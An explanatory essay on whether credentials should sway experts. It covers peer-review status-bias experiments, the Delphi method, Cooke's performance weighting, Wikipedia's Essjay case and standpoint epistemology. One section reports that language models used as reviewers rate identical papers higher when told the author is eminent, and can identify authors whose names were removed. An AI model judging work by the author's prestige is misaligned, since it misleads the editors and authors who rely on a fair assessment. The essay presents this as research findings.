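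Even an accurate list of who knows what leaves out any knowledge that nobody thought to list. Penrod and Heuer (1998) describe a drug trial in which the American judge Scott Wright let jurors ask questions. The jury asked to see a video of the drug deal a second time, and then a third time during deliberations. One juror had spotted a tear in the dealer's trousers on the video, so the jury asked for the defendant's trousers, which the prosecution had almost left out of the evidence. They had a matching tear, and the jury found him guilty within minutes. The judge thought the police, the FBI and the prosecutors had probably watched the video a thousand times without noticing the tear.

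## Do experts judge the same work differently when they know who wrote it?

In peer review, a journal or conference asks other experts to read a paper and recommend whether to accept it. Researchers can send many experts the same paper and change only the name on it, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of someone's credentials than it would be in a meeting. In *single-blind review*, the reviewers know the authors' names, but the authors don't know the reviewers'. In *double-blind review*, neither side knows the other's names.

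### One paper under two names

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) measured status bias using a finance paper that Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua wrote together. Smith won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations by 2021. Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute, had 42. A journal editor invited 3,299 researchers to review the finance paper. Some saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's, and some no name. Nobody had posted or presented the paper before, so reviewers couldn't identify the authors by searching for it.

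There were five conditions. The numbers come from the team's conference abstract, *Association Between Author Prominence and Peer Reviewers’ Willingness to Review*:

| Name in the invitation | Name on the paper | Researchers invited | Reports received |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 576 | 110 |
| None | Smith | 696 | 102 |
| None | Inoua | 739 | 101 |
| Smith | Smith | 507 | 107 |
| Inoua | Inoua | 781 | 114 |

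People who agree to review a paper because a Nobel laureate wrote it may differ from people who would review anything. In the first three conditions everyone answered the same anonymous invitation, so this can't explain any difference between their verdicts. The main results come from the 313 reports in those conditions:

| Name on the paper | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
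| Smith | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Inoua | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |

Compared with the anonymous condition, Smith's name lowered the share of rejections by 26 points, and Inoua's raised it by 17. Without that condition, the researchers would have found a 43-point gap between Smith and Inoua but couldn't have told whether Smith's name helped, Inoua's hurt, or both. The anonymous verdicts still don't measure what the paper deserved, because a reviewer who sees no name may imagine a typical author, who would be less eminent than Smith and better known than Inoua.

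The name in the invitation also affected whether researchers agreed to review. Of those who replied, 38.5% agreed when the invitation named Smith, 30.7% when it named no author, and 28.5% when it named Inoua. The difference between the last two figures could be due to chance.

Reviewers who knew a paper was Inoua's when they agreed to review it judged it less harshly than those who learned his name later. This offset part of his penalty, and when the invitation named him, his results were no longer significantly worse than with full anonymity. In ordinary single-blind review, reviewers often know the author's name before they agree, so the 65% probably overstates what an unknown author faces there.

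Huber and colleagues suspect a *halo effect*, in which a good impression of one thing spreads to others. They doubt that friendship or flattery explains the results, because few reviewers could have known Smith personally and the reports were anonymous. Reviewers with many citations of their own were affected as much as the rest.

The halo effect extended to specific judgements. About a fifth of reviewers agreed that the paper's information was new when it carried Inoua's name, compared with about three-fifths when it carried Smith's. The shares were similar for agreement that the data supported the paper's conclusions.

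This is strong evidence that an author's name can change experts' verdicts, but it comes from one paper and two authors very far apart in professional standing. It can't show how much the name matters when the authors are closer in standing, such as a professor and a lecturer.

### Fake papers and old papers

The surgeon Kanu Okike and colleagues wrote a fake study of communication during surgery, named two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons as its authors, planted five subtle errors in it, and had 119 reviewers assess it. According to Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016), 87% of the reviewers who saw the names recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of those who didn't.

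The two groups found equally few of the errors. In Retraction Watch's interview *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors’ identities* (2016), Okike said that reviewers caught fewer than one of the five on average. There is therefore no sign that seeing the names made reviewers read less carefully. Those who saw them seem to have read the same things but judged them more generously, giving ratings about one point higher out of ten. But when reviewers find so few errors, a difference in care would be hard to detect. One reader of the interview also pointed out that the experiment had no version with unknown authors, so it could show whether fame raised ratings but not whether obscurity lowered them.

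*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes an older study that tested whether reviewers penalise unknown authors. Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci took twelve papers published in prestigious psychology journals and resubmitted them to the same journals under invented names and institutions. The journals recognised three and rejected eight of the other nine, often citing serious flaws in method.

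This result is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because nobody resubmitted the papers under their original names for comparison. Suppose a journal rejects 80% of submissions, and a second set of reviewers agrees with the first no more often than chance would predict. It would then reject at least eight of nine previously accepted papers 44% of the time, whoever had written them. Real reviewers may agree somewhat more often than that, but often not by much. When a large machine-learning conference sent some papers through two separate committees, the results suggested that a second committee would accept only 38–64% of the papers the first had accepted.

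### Experiments on real submissions

The economist Rebecca Blank tested how much names matter for ordinary papers by randomly deciding which reviewers saw the authors' names on 1,498 papers submitted to the *American Economic Review* in the late 1980s. As Tomkins and colleagues summarise it, hiding the names made no significant difference to authors from the highest- or lowest-ranked institutions. Authors from middle-ranked institutions did better when reviewers could see their names, as did foreign authors and those outside universities.

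Blank's trial therefore doesn't fit the simple view that names help those at the top at everyone else's expense. Perhaps a respectable affiliation reassures reviewers about an unfamiliar author, whereas they can often guess who wrote a leading economist's paper even when the name is removed.

Tomkins and colleagues ran an experiment at WSDM 2017, a conference on web search and data mining. Nearly all of its 500 papers had four reviewers, two who could see the authors' names and two who couldn't. The researchers used the blinded reviewers' scores to measure each paper's quality, then tested whether the names helped predict the other two reviewers' verdicts after accounting for quality.

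When reviewers knew who wrote a paper, prestige raised its odds of a favourable verdict. Among papers that blind reviewers had scored equally, those odds were 1.63 times as high for a paper with a famous author, 1.58 times for one from a top university and 2.10 times for one from a top company. If a paper would otherwise have a 30% chance of a favourable verdict, a famous author would raise it to 41%, a top university to 40% and a top company to 47%.

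However, two blinded reviewers measure quality imperfectly, which could inflate the multipliers. Their scores for the same paper had a correlation of only 0.38, so an author's fame can be evidence of quality that both reviewers missed. Suppose that half of famous authors' papers are good but only a fifth of other people's are, and that every reviewer judges correctly 80% of the time without seeing any names. Among papers that two such reviewers liked, a third reviewer would like 76% of the famous authors' papers and 68% of the others', which is an odds multiplier of about 1.5 without any bias.

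The example may exaggerate how much better famous authors are, but it shows why the WSDM figures are weaker evidence than they look. A better comparison would test whether reviewers who saw the names favoured famous authors more than blinded reviewers did. Shah (2023) notes in *The Role of Author Identities in Peer Review* that other researchers have also raised concerns about the experiment's design and methods.

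Reviewers at WSDM also chose which papers they wanted to review. Those who could see authors' names asked for 19.9 papers on average, compared with 24.9 for those who couldn't, and slightly favoured papers from top universities and companies. As in the finance experiment, names influenced both who read a paper and what they thought of it.

The journal *Functional Ecology* ran a larger trial on 3,739 papers submitted to it from 2019 to 2022. Every author submitted an anonymous manuscript, and the journal added a title page with the authors' details to a random half. *Double-blind peer review affects reviewer ratings and editor decisions* (2023) reports that papers without names received lower ratings on average and fewer invitations to revise. Papers whose first authors lived in richer or more English-speaking countries did much better than other papers when reviewers could see the names,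 but about the same as other papers when they couldn't. Hiding names had no effect on differences between men and women.

Reviewers may treat an author's country as a sign of competence, much as they would a credential. The pattern looks more like a bonus than a penalty. Charles Fox, who led the trial, says in the British Ecological Society's *Double-anonymous peer review reduces reviewer bias, finds three-year trial* that authors from these countries benefit significantly when reviewers can identify them. Srivastava, Bernardino and colleagues (2024), in *Editors Are Biased Too*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the editors were biased as well, even after allowing for the reviewers' bias and the quality of the papers.

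### Before and after a change of rules

Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy (2021), in *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?*, used a policy change at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews of both accepted and rejected papers. ICLR began hiding authors' names from reviewers in 2018. The researchers analysed 5,027 papers and ranked them by how many citations their authors' earlier work had received.

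After the change, scores fell for papers in the top third of this ranking but didn't change significantly for the middle or bottom third. The top third's chances of acceptance didn't change significantly either, probably because many of these papers were good enough to get in without the higher scores. Reviewers also disagreed more once the names were gone, as one would expect if seeing the names had pushed their scores in the same direction.

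Papers and reviewers change from year to year, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of names as well as a randomised trial can. As a check, Sun and colleagues compared 2018 with 2019, when names were hidden in both years, and found no significant change in any group's scores. They also applied a simpler statistical test to the change of policy, assuming that the effect rises steadily with an author's prestige, and found no effect. If only the most prominent authors benefit from being named, as this study suggests, such a test could easily miss it.

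This may explain some of the disagreement between studies. Another reason is that reviewers can sometimes tell who wrote a paper even when the name is hidden. *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review* describes an early trial in which blinding worked for only 73% of reviewers. If the rest recognise the authors, the measured difference between blinded and unblinded review will be too small.

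Comparisons can mislead in the other direction when authors choose whether to be anonymous. *Peer review trends in six fisheries science journals* reports that journals rejected double-blind submissions considerably more often than single-blind ones. But only about 5% of submissions were double-blind, and people who ask for anonymity may differ from those who don't.

Effects also look smaller when researchers average them over papers whose acceptance or rejection is already clear. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied over 18,000 submissions to ICLR 2026. The conference hides authors' names from reviewers, but many authors post their papers online before review begins, where reviewers can find them. The study compared these papers with ones that weren't online under their authors' names before the decision.

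Across ten tiers of institutions ranked by reputation, average ratings rose from the bottom tier to the top by about 0.64 points out of ten for papers already online and 0.45 for the others. The 0.19-point difference is small, but it mattered most for papers close to the line between acceptance and rejection. It may also be an overestimate, because authors who post early tend to come from more prestigious institutions and may post the papers they are proudest of.

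### Language models as reviewers

Some reviewers now use AI models to help them write reviews, and authors' names may affect the models' output too. Researchers can test this easily by giving a model the same paper thousands of times with different authors' names, because the model retains nothing from earlier trials.

Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, tested whether GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, judged the same papers differently when it was told who wrote them. They removed the authors' names from ten papers in a leading journal and added invented authors at Harvard, Stanford or one of two little-known public universities nearby. Naming an author cut the model's rate of recommending rejection by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rate of 6.7%. The average was low because all ten papers had been good enough to publish.

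Whether a paper named an author mattered more than the prestige of the university. The rejection rate was about 0.5 points higher for papers from low-prestige universities than for those from high-prestige ones, but this result was not statistically robust. On these figures, a paper from an obscure university still did better than one with no named author, which was not true of Inoua's paper in the finance experiment. The model also gave low-prestige papers slightly lower quality scores, by about 1% when acting as editor, and this finding was more reliable.

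Newer models show a similar tendency. Zhao and colleagues had five of them rate 600 ICLR submissions, describing the author either as little known or as a senior researcher with over 100,000 citations. All but GPT-5.6 Sol rated the same paper higher when the author was described as eminent, by 0.2 to 0.6 points out of ten.

A model can also recognize who wrote a paper even when the names are removed. Before Howell and colleagues reworded the titles and abstracts, GPT-4o-mini could identify who actually wrote six of the ten papers, apparently because its training data included earlier versions of the papers or news reports about them.

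### Evidence about what reviewers can't check

These experiments show that authors' names change reviewers' verdicts, but they don't show that reviewers are wrong to consider those names. Howell and colleagues argue that prestige carried no information about the work in their audit, because the papers were identical. But reviewers who see only one version, like those in the finance experiment, have no way of knowing that a colleague is reading the same paper under another name.

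The best reason for considering who wrote a paper is that reviewers can't check everything. They rarely repeat an experiment or inspect all the data, and they may not have time to verify every line of a long proof. The reviewers in Okike's study missed most of the planted errors. Shah lists reasons theoretical computer scientists have given for wanting to see names. They say an author's record can give them more confidence in a wild idea or a proof that is hard to check, reveal a history of bad work, and help them decide where to spend their time. In the source-reliability model, the author is a source for whatever the reviewer has to take on trust.

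A modest difference in reliability can reasonably lead to a large difference in verdicts. Suppose a reviewer finds nothing wrong with the parts of a paper they can check, and knows from experience that the parts they can't check are sound in 90% of such papers by established authors and 75% of those by newcomers. If they recommend publication only when they are at least 80% sure that a paper is sound, they will recommend all of these papers by established authors and none of those by newcomers. So the 43-point gap between Smith and Inoua doesn't by itself measure how much the reviewers overrated fame.

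This defence, however, covers only what reviewers can't see. Huber and colleagues also asked whether the figures and tables were appropriate, and reviewers rated them higher with Smith's name on the paper and lower with Inoua's. A Nobel Prize is very weak evidence about a table that reviewers can see for themselves, and 42 citations are evidence of a short record rather than a bad one.

Shah tested whether reviewers who had already judged a paper changed their assessment after learning who wrote it. At ITCS 2023, a theoretical computer science conference, reviewers saw the authors' names only after submitting a review, which they could then change. Reviewers changed the overall score in 32 (7.1%) of the 451 reviews he analysed, and the changes were not significantly related to the rank of the authors' institutions.

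So reviewers who read a paper before seeing the authors' names made little use of the names, even in a field where some people say reviewers need them. But people may be reluctant to revise a score they have just given, and these reviewers knew that someone would analyse their changes. A few instead changed how expert they said they were. Reviewers were slightly more likely to raise their stated expertise when the authors' institution fitted their verdict, for example when they had liked a paper from a highly ranked department. Only 17 reviews changed in this way, so this is weak evidence.

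### What happened to the papers afterwards

Sun and colleagues counted how often other researchers cited ICLR's rejected papers over two years. The papers rejected in 2018, when reviewers couldn't see authors' names, had fewer citations than those rejected in 2017, when they could. This suggests that reviewers got better at spotting weak papers when names were hidden. If names helped reviewers pick better papers, we would expect more good papers among the 2018 rejections.

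The result counts against the case for showing reviewers authors' names, but not decisively. Sun and colleagues point out that original work often takes longer to attract citations. Blinded reviewers may have been harsher on unusual ideas, which a famous name had previously helped persuade reviewers to accept. Authors also began posting their papers later. In 2017, 12% of papers first appeared online after the decision, compared with 55% in 2018. The low citation counts in 2018 were clearest for those late papers. This fits the idea that true anonymity improves decisions, but authors may also have posted their best work early.

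Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026), in *Bias at the Borderline*, studied 10,416 ICLR papers from 2019 to 2025 that reviewers had scored close to the acceptance threshold. A senior member of the programme, called an area chair, decides whether to accept such papers. At the same scores, acceptance rates were 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower for papers without an author from a top-25 institution.

The gap was 3.4 points for papers that were online under their authors' names before the decision and 0.2 points for the rest. Under a stricter statistical test, the overall gap in 2019–2025 could still have been due to chance, but the gap appeared again in 2026, at 2.8 points, and was significant under that test.

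The researchers then asked whether area chairs had held authors from less prestigious institutions to a higher standard. If so, the accepted papers from those institutions should have turned out better than other accepted papers with the same scores, because only the stronger ones would have been let in. The rejected papers from those institutions should also have done better than other rejected papers, because some good ones would have been turned away. Instead, papers from less prestigious institutions received fewer citations than equally scored papers from top ones, whether ICLR had accepted them or not.

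This is the best evidence that reputation can give experts information that their scores don't capture. Ibrahim and colleagues think the area chairs may have used authors' names as a roughly accurate guide to quality. Double-blind review is meant to prevent such judgements even when they are accurate. The ratings in Zhao and colleagues' study also suggest that reputation can be informative. About 70% of the advantage of top institutions remained when the authors' names weren't online, so much of it probably comes from the papers themselves.

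But citations can't reliably settle this dispute, because people decide what to read and cite partly by who wrote it. Ibrahim and colleagues adjusted for how widely cited the authors already were, but they acknowledge that papers by prestigious authors could still have received more attention than equally good papers by others. If so, less prestigious authors could have been held to a higher standard even if their citation counts don't reflect it.

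### Counting the same reputation again

In 1968, the sociologist Robert Merton argued that eminent scientists get too much credit for their contributions and unknown scientists too little for comparable ones. He called this the *Matthew effect*, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have are given more.

The effect doesn't require anyone to be unreasonable. Suppose that an author's record, counted once, doubles the odds that a new paper is sound, and that the paper itself leaves the question at even odds. Two reviewers each take the record into account before writing their reports. An editor then reads both reports as if they were independent judgements of the paper, and considers the record as well. The editor has now counted it three times. The table shows what this does to the editor's estimate, with a newcomer whose record halves the odds for comparison:

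| Times the record is counted | Established author's paper is sound | Newcomer's paper is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

Only the first row is justified. Each person gave the record a reasonable weight, but together they turned a moderate difference between the authors into near certainty about both. A reader who trusts the paper more because a good journal published it, and more again because of who wrote it, counts the record a fourth time.

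A researcher's record also depends on these decisions. Suppose two equally able researchers, one known and one not, each submit five papers of the same quality and face the rejection rates that Smith's and Inoua's names produced. The known researcher will get about 3.9 papers past the first round, and the unknown one about 1.7. Anyone who later compares their publication lists will conclude that the known researcher is more than twice as productive. Few pairs of researchers differ in reputation as much as Smith and Inoua, so the usual effect must be smaller, but it can build up over a career.

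Newcomers may find it harder to get published where reviewers can see authors' names. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* reports that, in 71 leading computer science conferences, people who had not published at a conference before wrote a smaller share of its papers under single-blind review than under double-blind review, even after adjusting for the conference's size, age and reputation. However, the conferences chose their own rules, and those that welcome newcomers may also be more willing to hide names.

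## Should credentials be shown, hidden or used to decide who is heard?

A journal can remove the authors' names from a manuscript before review, but other groups need different rules. A panel estimating the risk of an epidemic has no manuscript to anonymise. An encyclopedia that anyone can edit can't easily check who its editors are, and an archive that receives 40,000 papers a month can't read them all with equal care.

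### Anonymous estimates

The best-known way of hiding who said what on an expert panel is the *Delphi method*, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed in the early 1950s. RAND's researchers distrusted ordinary meetings because earlier studies had convinced them that whoever talks most tends to sway the group, and that people who are good at swaying a group are not significantly more likely to be competent on the question.

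Khodyakov (2023) lists the method's four features as anonymity, repeated rounds, feedback and a statistical summary of the group's answer. A typical exercise goes like this:

1. A facilitator chooses the experts and sends them all the same questions.
2. Each expert answers privately, often with reasons.
3. The facilitator sends everyone a summary without names, usually the median (the middle answer) and the range that contains the middle half of the answers.
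4. Each expert keeps or revises their answer.
5. After two or more rounds, the facilitator takes the median of the last answers as the group's.

Suppose five experts estimate how many cases of a disease a port will have next year, and answer 20, 30, 40, 60 and 200. The median is 40. The expert who said 200 explains that the official figures leave out an outbreak in a sailors' hostel, and the facilitator passes this on. In the next round the answers are 40, 50, 60, 80 and 150, and the median is 60. The other experts now know about the outbreak, but not whether a professor or a trainee pointed it out.

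The answers needn't be single numbers. Nicholson, Mascaro and colleagues (2016), in *Delphi Elicitation for Strategic Risk Assessment*, asked tuberculosis specialists which factors influence which others, and how strongly. The facilitators combined the replies into one model, sent it back for the experts to reconsider, and built the final model from the revised replies. They ran the process by email and online software, so the experts never had to meet.

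In 1968 RAND tested the Delphi method on students at the University of California, Los Angeles, who gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 general-knowledge questions. Face-to-face discussion made the groups' estimates less accurate more often than not, while anonymous feedback usually improved them. In *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, Rowe and Wright later reviewed other researchers' experiments. Delphi groups did better than a plain average of separate answers in 12 studies, worse in two and equally well in two. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two.

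That is a good record, but anonymity may not be the reason for it. Members of a Delphi group also write instead of talking, and they answer more than once. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures, so the structure may matter more than the anonymity. They also warn that the typical laboratory version differs in important ways from the original idea. RAND's students, for instance, answered questions on which nobody had thirty years of experience to share.

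Agreement is also easy to mistake for accuracy. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reports that opinions usually converge a great deal over the rounds. But if the five experts had heard nothing about the hostel and had each moved halfway towards the median, their answers would have become 30, 35, 40, 50 and 120. The spread would have halved, but the median would still have been 40 and the group would have been no nearer the truth. The summary still shows everyone where the majority stands, even though anonymity hides who is eminent.

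What people hear between rounds therefore matters a lot. In *The Delphi Method, IV*, Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970) found that people changed more answers and became significantly more accurate when the summary came with a relevant fact. This fits the experiments on hidden profiles, where groups needed to hear facts that only one member had.

RAND also published one of the harshest critiques of the method. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and wanted researchers to replace it with properly designed questionnaires. The later comparisons address part of this complaint by showing that the procedure can improve estimates, though they don't establish that any particular panel, with its own facilitator and wording, will be accurate.

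### What is lost with the names

If the expert who said 200 is anonymous, the other experts can't ask them directly how many sailors fell ill. They can ask through the facilitator, but then they rely heavily on one person. OTexts' *The Delphi method*, a chapter in a forecasting textbook, points out that when the experts don't meet, the facilitator becomes responsible for passing on important information. A facilitator who knows little about disease might leave out the remark about the hostel, thinking it a minor detail.

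The murder mystery experiments suggest that groups do better when members know who holds which clues, and strict anonymity removes that information. A facilitator could keep some of it by writing "someone who has inspected the hostel says" and leaving out the name and title. That gives the others a reason to take the remark seriously without telling them how eminent its author is, though on a panel of five it may also reveal who the author is.

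Hiding names also reduces accountability, because someone whose name will never appear beside an estimate risks little by making it carelessly. CERN Courier (2026) describes an archive that can suspend researchers for a year if they post a paper containing unchecked output from an AI model, such as citations of papers that don't exist. The archive holds every named author responsible for the whole paper, and it could hardly enforce this rule if it couldn't identify them.

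But names can be hidden from the people judging a claim and still be known to others. A journal editor can know the authors' names while the reviewers don't, and readers can learn them on publication. A panel could likewise publish its members' names and estimates once it has finished. This would keep most of the accountability, though experts who expect their estimates to be published under their names may give safer ones.

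Reviewers can sometimes tell who wrote a paper even when the names are hidden. In the trial at *Functional Ecology*, about 60% of reviewers of anonymous papers said they knew or suspected who had written them. Fox (2023), in *Double-anonymous review is an effective way of combating status bias*, reports that these guesses were at least partly right 90% of the time. Reviewers based their guesses on the study's location, species, methods and citations.

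Roughly 54% of the blinded reviewers had some correct idea of who the authors were, so the trial probably understates the effect of perfect blinding. Still, hiding names changed how papers from different countries fared.

The editors had feared that people would refuse to review papers by unnamed authors, but in the trial people were more willing to review them, and decisions came about three and a half days sooner. Fox advises journals against making anonymity optional, because authors from rich countries, who gain most from being named, are less likely to choose it.

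### Testing the experts instead

Because status predicts accuracy so weakly, a panel could ignore it and test its members instead. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, devised a way to do this. Besides the panel's main questions, each expert answers *seed questions* from the same field, whose true answers the organisers know or will soon learn. Experts who do well on the seed questions have their answers to the main questions weighted more heavily.

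For each quantity, the experts give a low, a middle and a high value, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below, respectively. Cooke and Goossens (2008) explain how these answers turn into weights in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*.

Part of the weight is *calibration*, which measures whether the expert's probabilities fit what happened. If the ranges are right, then in 20 seed questions about one true answer should fall below the low value, nine between low and middle, nine between middle and high, and one above. The organisers compare the actual shares (s) with the expected ones (p) over N questions by calculating

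2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

This is zero for a perfect match and grows as the match gets worse. The calibration score is the probability of a mismatch at least this large if the expert's probabilities were correct. It is near 1 for a close match and near 0 for a bad one.

The other part is *information*, which is higher when the ranges are narrow. Somebody who says that a bridge weighs between one kilogram and a billion tonnes is safe but useless. The weight is then

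weight = calibration × information

except that experts whose calibration falls below a minimum get no weight at all. Here are three invented experts, with made-up information scores and no minimum:

| Expert | True answers below low value | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above high value | Calibration | Information | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 10 | 8 | 1 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 88% |
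| Ben | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0.006 | 2.0 | 1% |
| Carla | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 11% |

Ben is overconfident. His ranges are the narrowest, but the truth fell outside them eight times in 20, when it should have done so twice. Carla is too cautious, since her ranges always contained the truth. Suppose the panel is estimating the chance that a chemical leak will reach a town's wells. Ana says 10%, Ben 60% and Carla 20%. The panel's answer is 30% with equal weights and about 12% with Cooke's. Neither result would change if Ben were the only professor on the panel.

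Experts can raise their information score by narrowing their ranges, but this seldom helps them because their calibration score falls quickly when the true values are outside those ranges. Cooke designed the scoring so that, given enough questions, experts can expect the most weight by stating what they really believe.

By 2008 the Delft researchers had collected 45 panels with more than 500 experts, on subjects from nuclear accidents to volcanoes and bank losses. It is hard to tell whether the weights help, because weights chosen to suit a set of questions will do well on those same questions. Abigail Colson and Cooke tried to allow for this in 2017 with 33 newer studies. Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 when they set and tested the weights on the same questions, and in 26 when they set the weights on 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest.

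That is still a clear majority, but Cooke was assessing his own method, using a score that multiplies calibration by information. On the held-out questions, equal weights were better calibrated, and performance weights scored higher because their ranges were about half as vague. Someone building a flood barrier might prefer the wide, well-calibrated range, while someone choosing between two treatments may need the narrower one.

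Luck also has a large effect on calibration scores. Two experts whose probabilities are both exactly right can score almost anywhere between 0 and 1, and about a third of the time one will score more than three times as high as the other. The harm is limited because both experts are good, but the panel loses some of the benefit of averaging them.

The method also needs suitable seed questions. Researchers can't ethically poison people to measure a chemical's toxicity, but experts can estimate the results of animal experiments they haven't seen. Cooke and Goossens cite evidence that performance on general knowledge questions doesn't predict how well experts answer in their own field, so those questions are unsuitable. The method can't score experts where no relevant measurements exist, as in much of philosophy.

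Cooke and Goossens ask organisers not to prejudge experts before scoring them, and they want the experts' names and answers available for later checking. It still seems reasonable to consider credentials earlier, when deciding whom to invite, as long as a few people with modest credentials are invited too. Otherwise they would have no chance to score well.

### Wikipedia's false professor

Most discussions have no way to test what their participants know. Wikipedia's editors argue over articles under invented names, and one of the most trusted once called himself Essjay. He said he was a tenured professor of religion with a doctorate in theology, and *The New Yorker* described him that way in 2006. In early 2007 the magazine admitted that he was Ryan Jordan, aged 24, who had no advanced degree and had never taught. He had sometimes cited these false credentials to win arguments about what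 articles should say.

Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, suggested a way for editors to have their credentials verified. Others proposed an opposing policy, "Ignore all credentials", under which editors would judge a contribution by its content and sources, whatever the contributor claimed to be.

Wikipedia's "Credentials matter" essay replies to such proposals. It concedes that some people abuse credentials, but argues that editors who don't respect them are a bigger problem for Wikipedia. Amateurs may not know enough to evaluate sources or to notice how little they understand, and professionals had complained that they found the site inhospitable. The essay says experts should still provide sources and shouldn't wave their degrees about "as a trump card".

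The two sides agree about sources, so they are closer than their titles suggest. If an editor says a church council met in a certain year and cites a standard history, other editors can look it up, and the editor's doctorate no longer matters. Jordan's false claims about himself would have done little damage in such a dispute.

They disagree about what sources can't settle. The essay's example is an article on the soul. Plato had a theory of it, and so does J. Z. Knight, who charges $1,000 to pass on the views of someone she says is a 35,000-year-old warrior from Atlantis. Both have published sources. Philosophers take Plato seriously and not Knight, but they rarely publish articles saying so, because they spend their time on work within their field rather than on arguing about what belongs in it. So a philosopher can tell other editors something true and useful that they would have trouble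 looking up.

This seems right, but it is also where a false professor could do the most harm. An editor who writes that no serious theologian holds a certain view is asking the others to rely on his knowledge of theologians. On a site where anyone can type "I am a professor", those words may be weak evidence that he has such knowledge. Suppose that 5% of the people in such disputes are professors and all say so, and that 5% of the others falsely say the same. Then only about half of the people who say they are professors are telling the truth.

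Verifying credentials would prevent false claims, but it takes work and requires people to give up some privacy. An easier test is to ask the supposed expert for a textbook or survey article that shows how the field treats the subject. A real theologian can usually name one quickly. An impostor with a good library can too, but the other editors can then consult the source themselves.

### Speakers who have to say who they are

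In many public arguments, people expect speakers to disclose their social position, or *standpoint*, rather than a degree, and expect listeners to believe them more or less because of it. The philosopher Flanigan (2022) criticises this expectation in *Credibility and the Standpoint Expectation*. *Standpoint epistemologists* hold that people who have experienced oppression, and have come to recognise it as oppression, can know things about it that others miss. Flanigan largely accepts this for the sake of argument. She notes that people only recognised sexual harassment as a distinct wrong once women took part in discussions of working conditions.

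She objects to treating standpoints as credentials. She imagines a retail worker who writes about living on the minimum wage, and an economist who writes that raising it will cause unemployment. Each has relevant knowledge. But if the worker writes that raising the wage won't cause unemployment, and offers her job as the reason to believe her, her experience doesn't match the question. Believing her for that reason is the same mistake as trusting a chemist about cancer because of his Nobel Prizes.

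Flanigan thinks the expectation makes this mistake more common and causes several other problems. Listeners may assume that one worker speaks for all. Members of a disadvantaged group who reach a newspaper or a university are often unusual in the ways that got them there. Speakers have a reason to exaggerate, as the rapper Notorious B.I.G. did when he said that Christmas "missed us" in his childhood, a claim his mother later denied. People who would rather keep their history private lose credibility by staying silent.

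She thinks discounting people for their standpoint is no better. Dismissing the economist as a rich white man doesn't show where his argument fails. She allows exceptions, such as when a speaker doesn't live by the standard he sets for everyone else.

Flanigan says that the practice is usually counterproductive, but her evidence for this is weaker than her examples. She cites psychological research suggesting that people reason worse when they are thinking about their identities, but admits that some of it is controversial and that the effects are probably small. She cites no study comparing listeners who knew a speaker's background with listeners who didn't, as journals have done with reviewers. Her case is strongest on policy questions, where having experienced a problem may be little help in knowing how to solve it.

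Miranda Fricker's 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice* examines the opposite failure. She defines *testimonial injustice* as a listener giving a speaker less credibility than they deserve because of prejudice about their social identity. Her main example comes from the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which an all-white jury in Alabama convicts Tom Robinson, a Black man, of rape, although the evidence shows he is telling the truth. An honest mistake, such as underrating a scientist after reading an inaccurate CV, doesn't count as testimonial injustice.

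Prejudice of this kind also wastes evidence. Suppose a speaker is right about yes-or-no questions 90% of the time, but a listener treats them as right only 60% of the time. A report that should raise the listener's belief from 0.50 to 0.90 then raises it only to 0.60. Fricker proposes that listeners notice when prejudice may be lowering their judgement of a speaker and correct it upwards. In this example, the correction should bring the listener's belief to 0.90, but no higher.

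Flanigan can accept this. She says that a responsible listener may have reason to give extra credit to people whom they tend to overlook. She objects to the further step of treating oppression as a qualification in its own right. Listeners cannot directly observe how prejudiced they are, so those who try to correct for it can easily correct too little or too much.

Hiding identity avoids that guesswork, because a listener who doesn't know a speaker's race or sex can't mark them down for it. But it works much better for a written proof than for testimony. The jury had to see Tom Robinson in court. The retail worker has to say where she works, or her readers have no reason to believe she knows what the job is like.

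### Choosing what to read first

All these rules assume that somebody is already listening. Most claims never get that far, and credentials often decide which ones do.

Suppose a researcher has time to read 20 of 200 new papers. Half are by established authors, and 30% of those are worth reading. The other half are by unknown authors, and 10% of those are worth reading. Someone who reads only established authors can expect to find six good papers, compared with four for someone who picks at random. That is a fair reason to start with established authors, and it doesn't require judging the papers left unread. Choosing the wrong paper to read wastes an hour, while a wrong verdict on a paper can mislead other people for years.

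But the pile also contains ten good papers by unknown authors. This reader will find none of them, and neither will anyone else if everyone reads the same way. It makes little difference to those ten authors that no one has judged their work to be false. Mistakes in the filter are also hard to notice, because a reader who never opens an unknown author's paper won't know if the 10% becomes 25%. If the reader gave five of the 20 places to unknown authors, they would find about one fewer good paper on average, but they could keep that estimate up to date.

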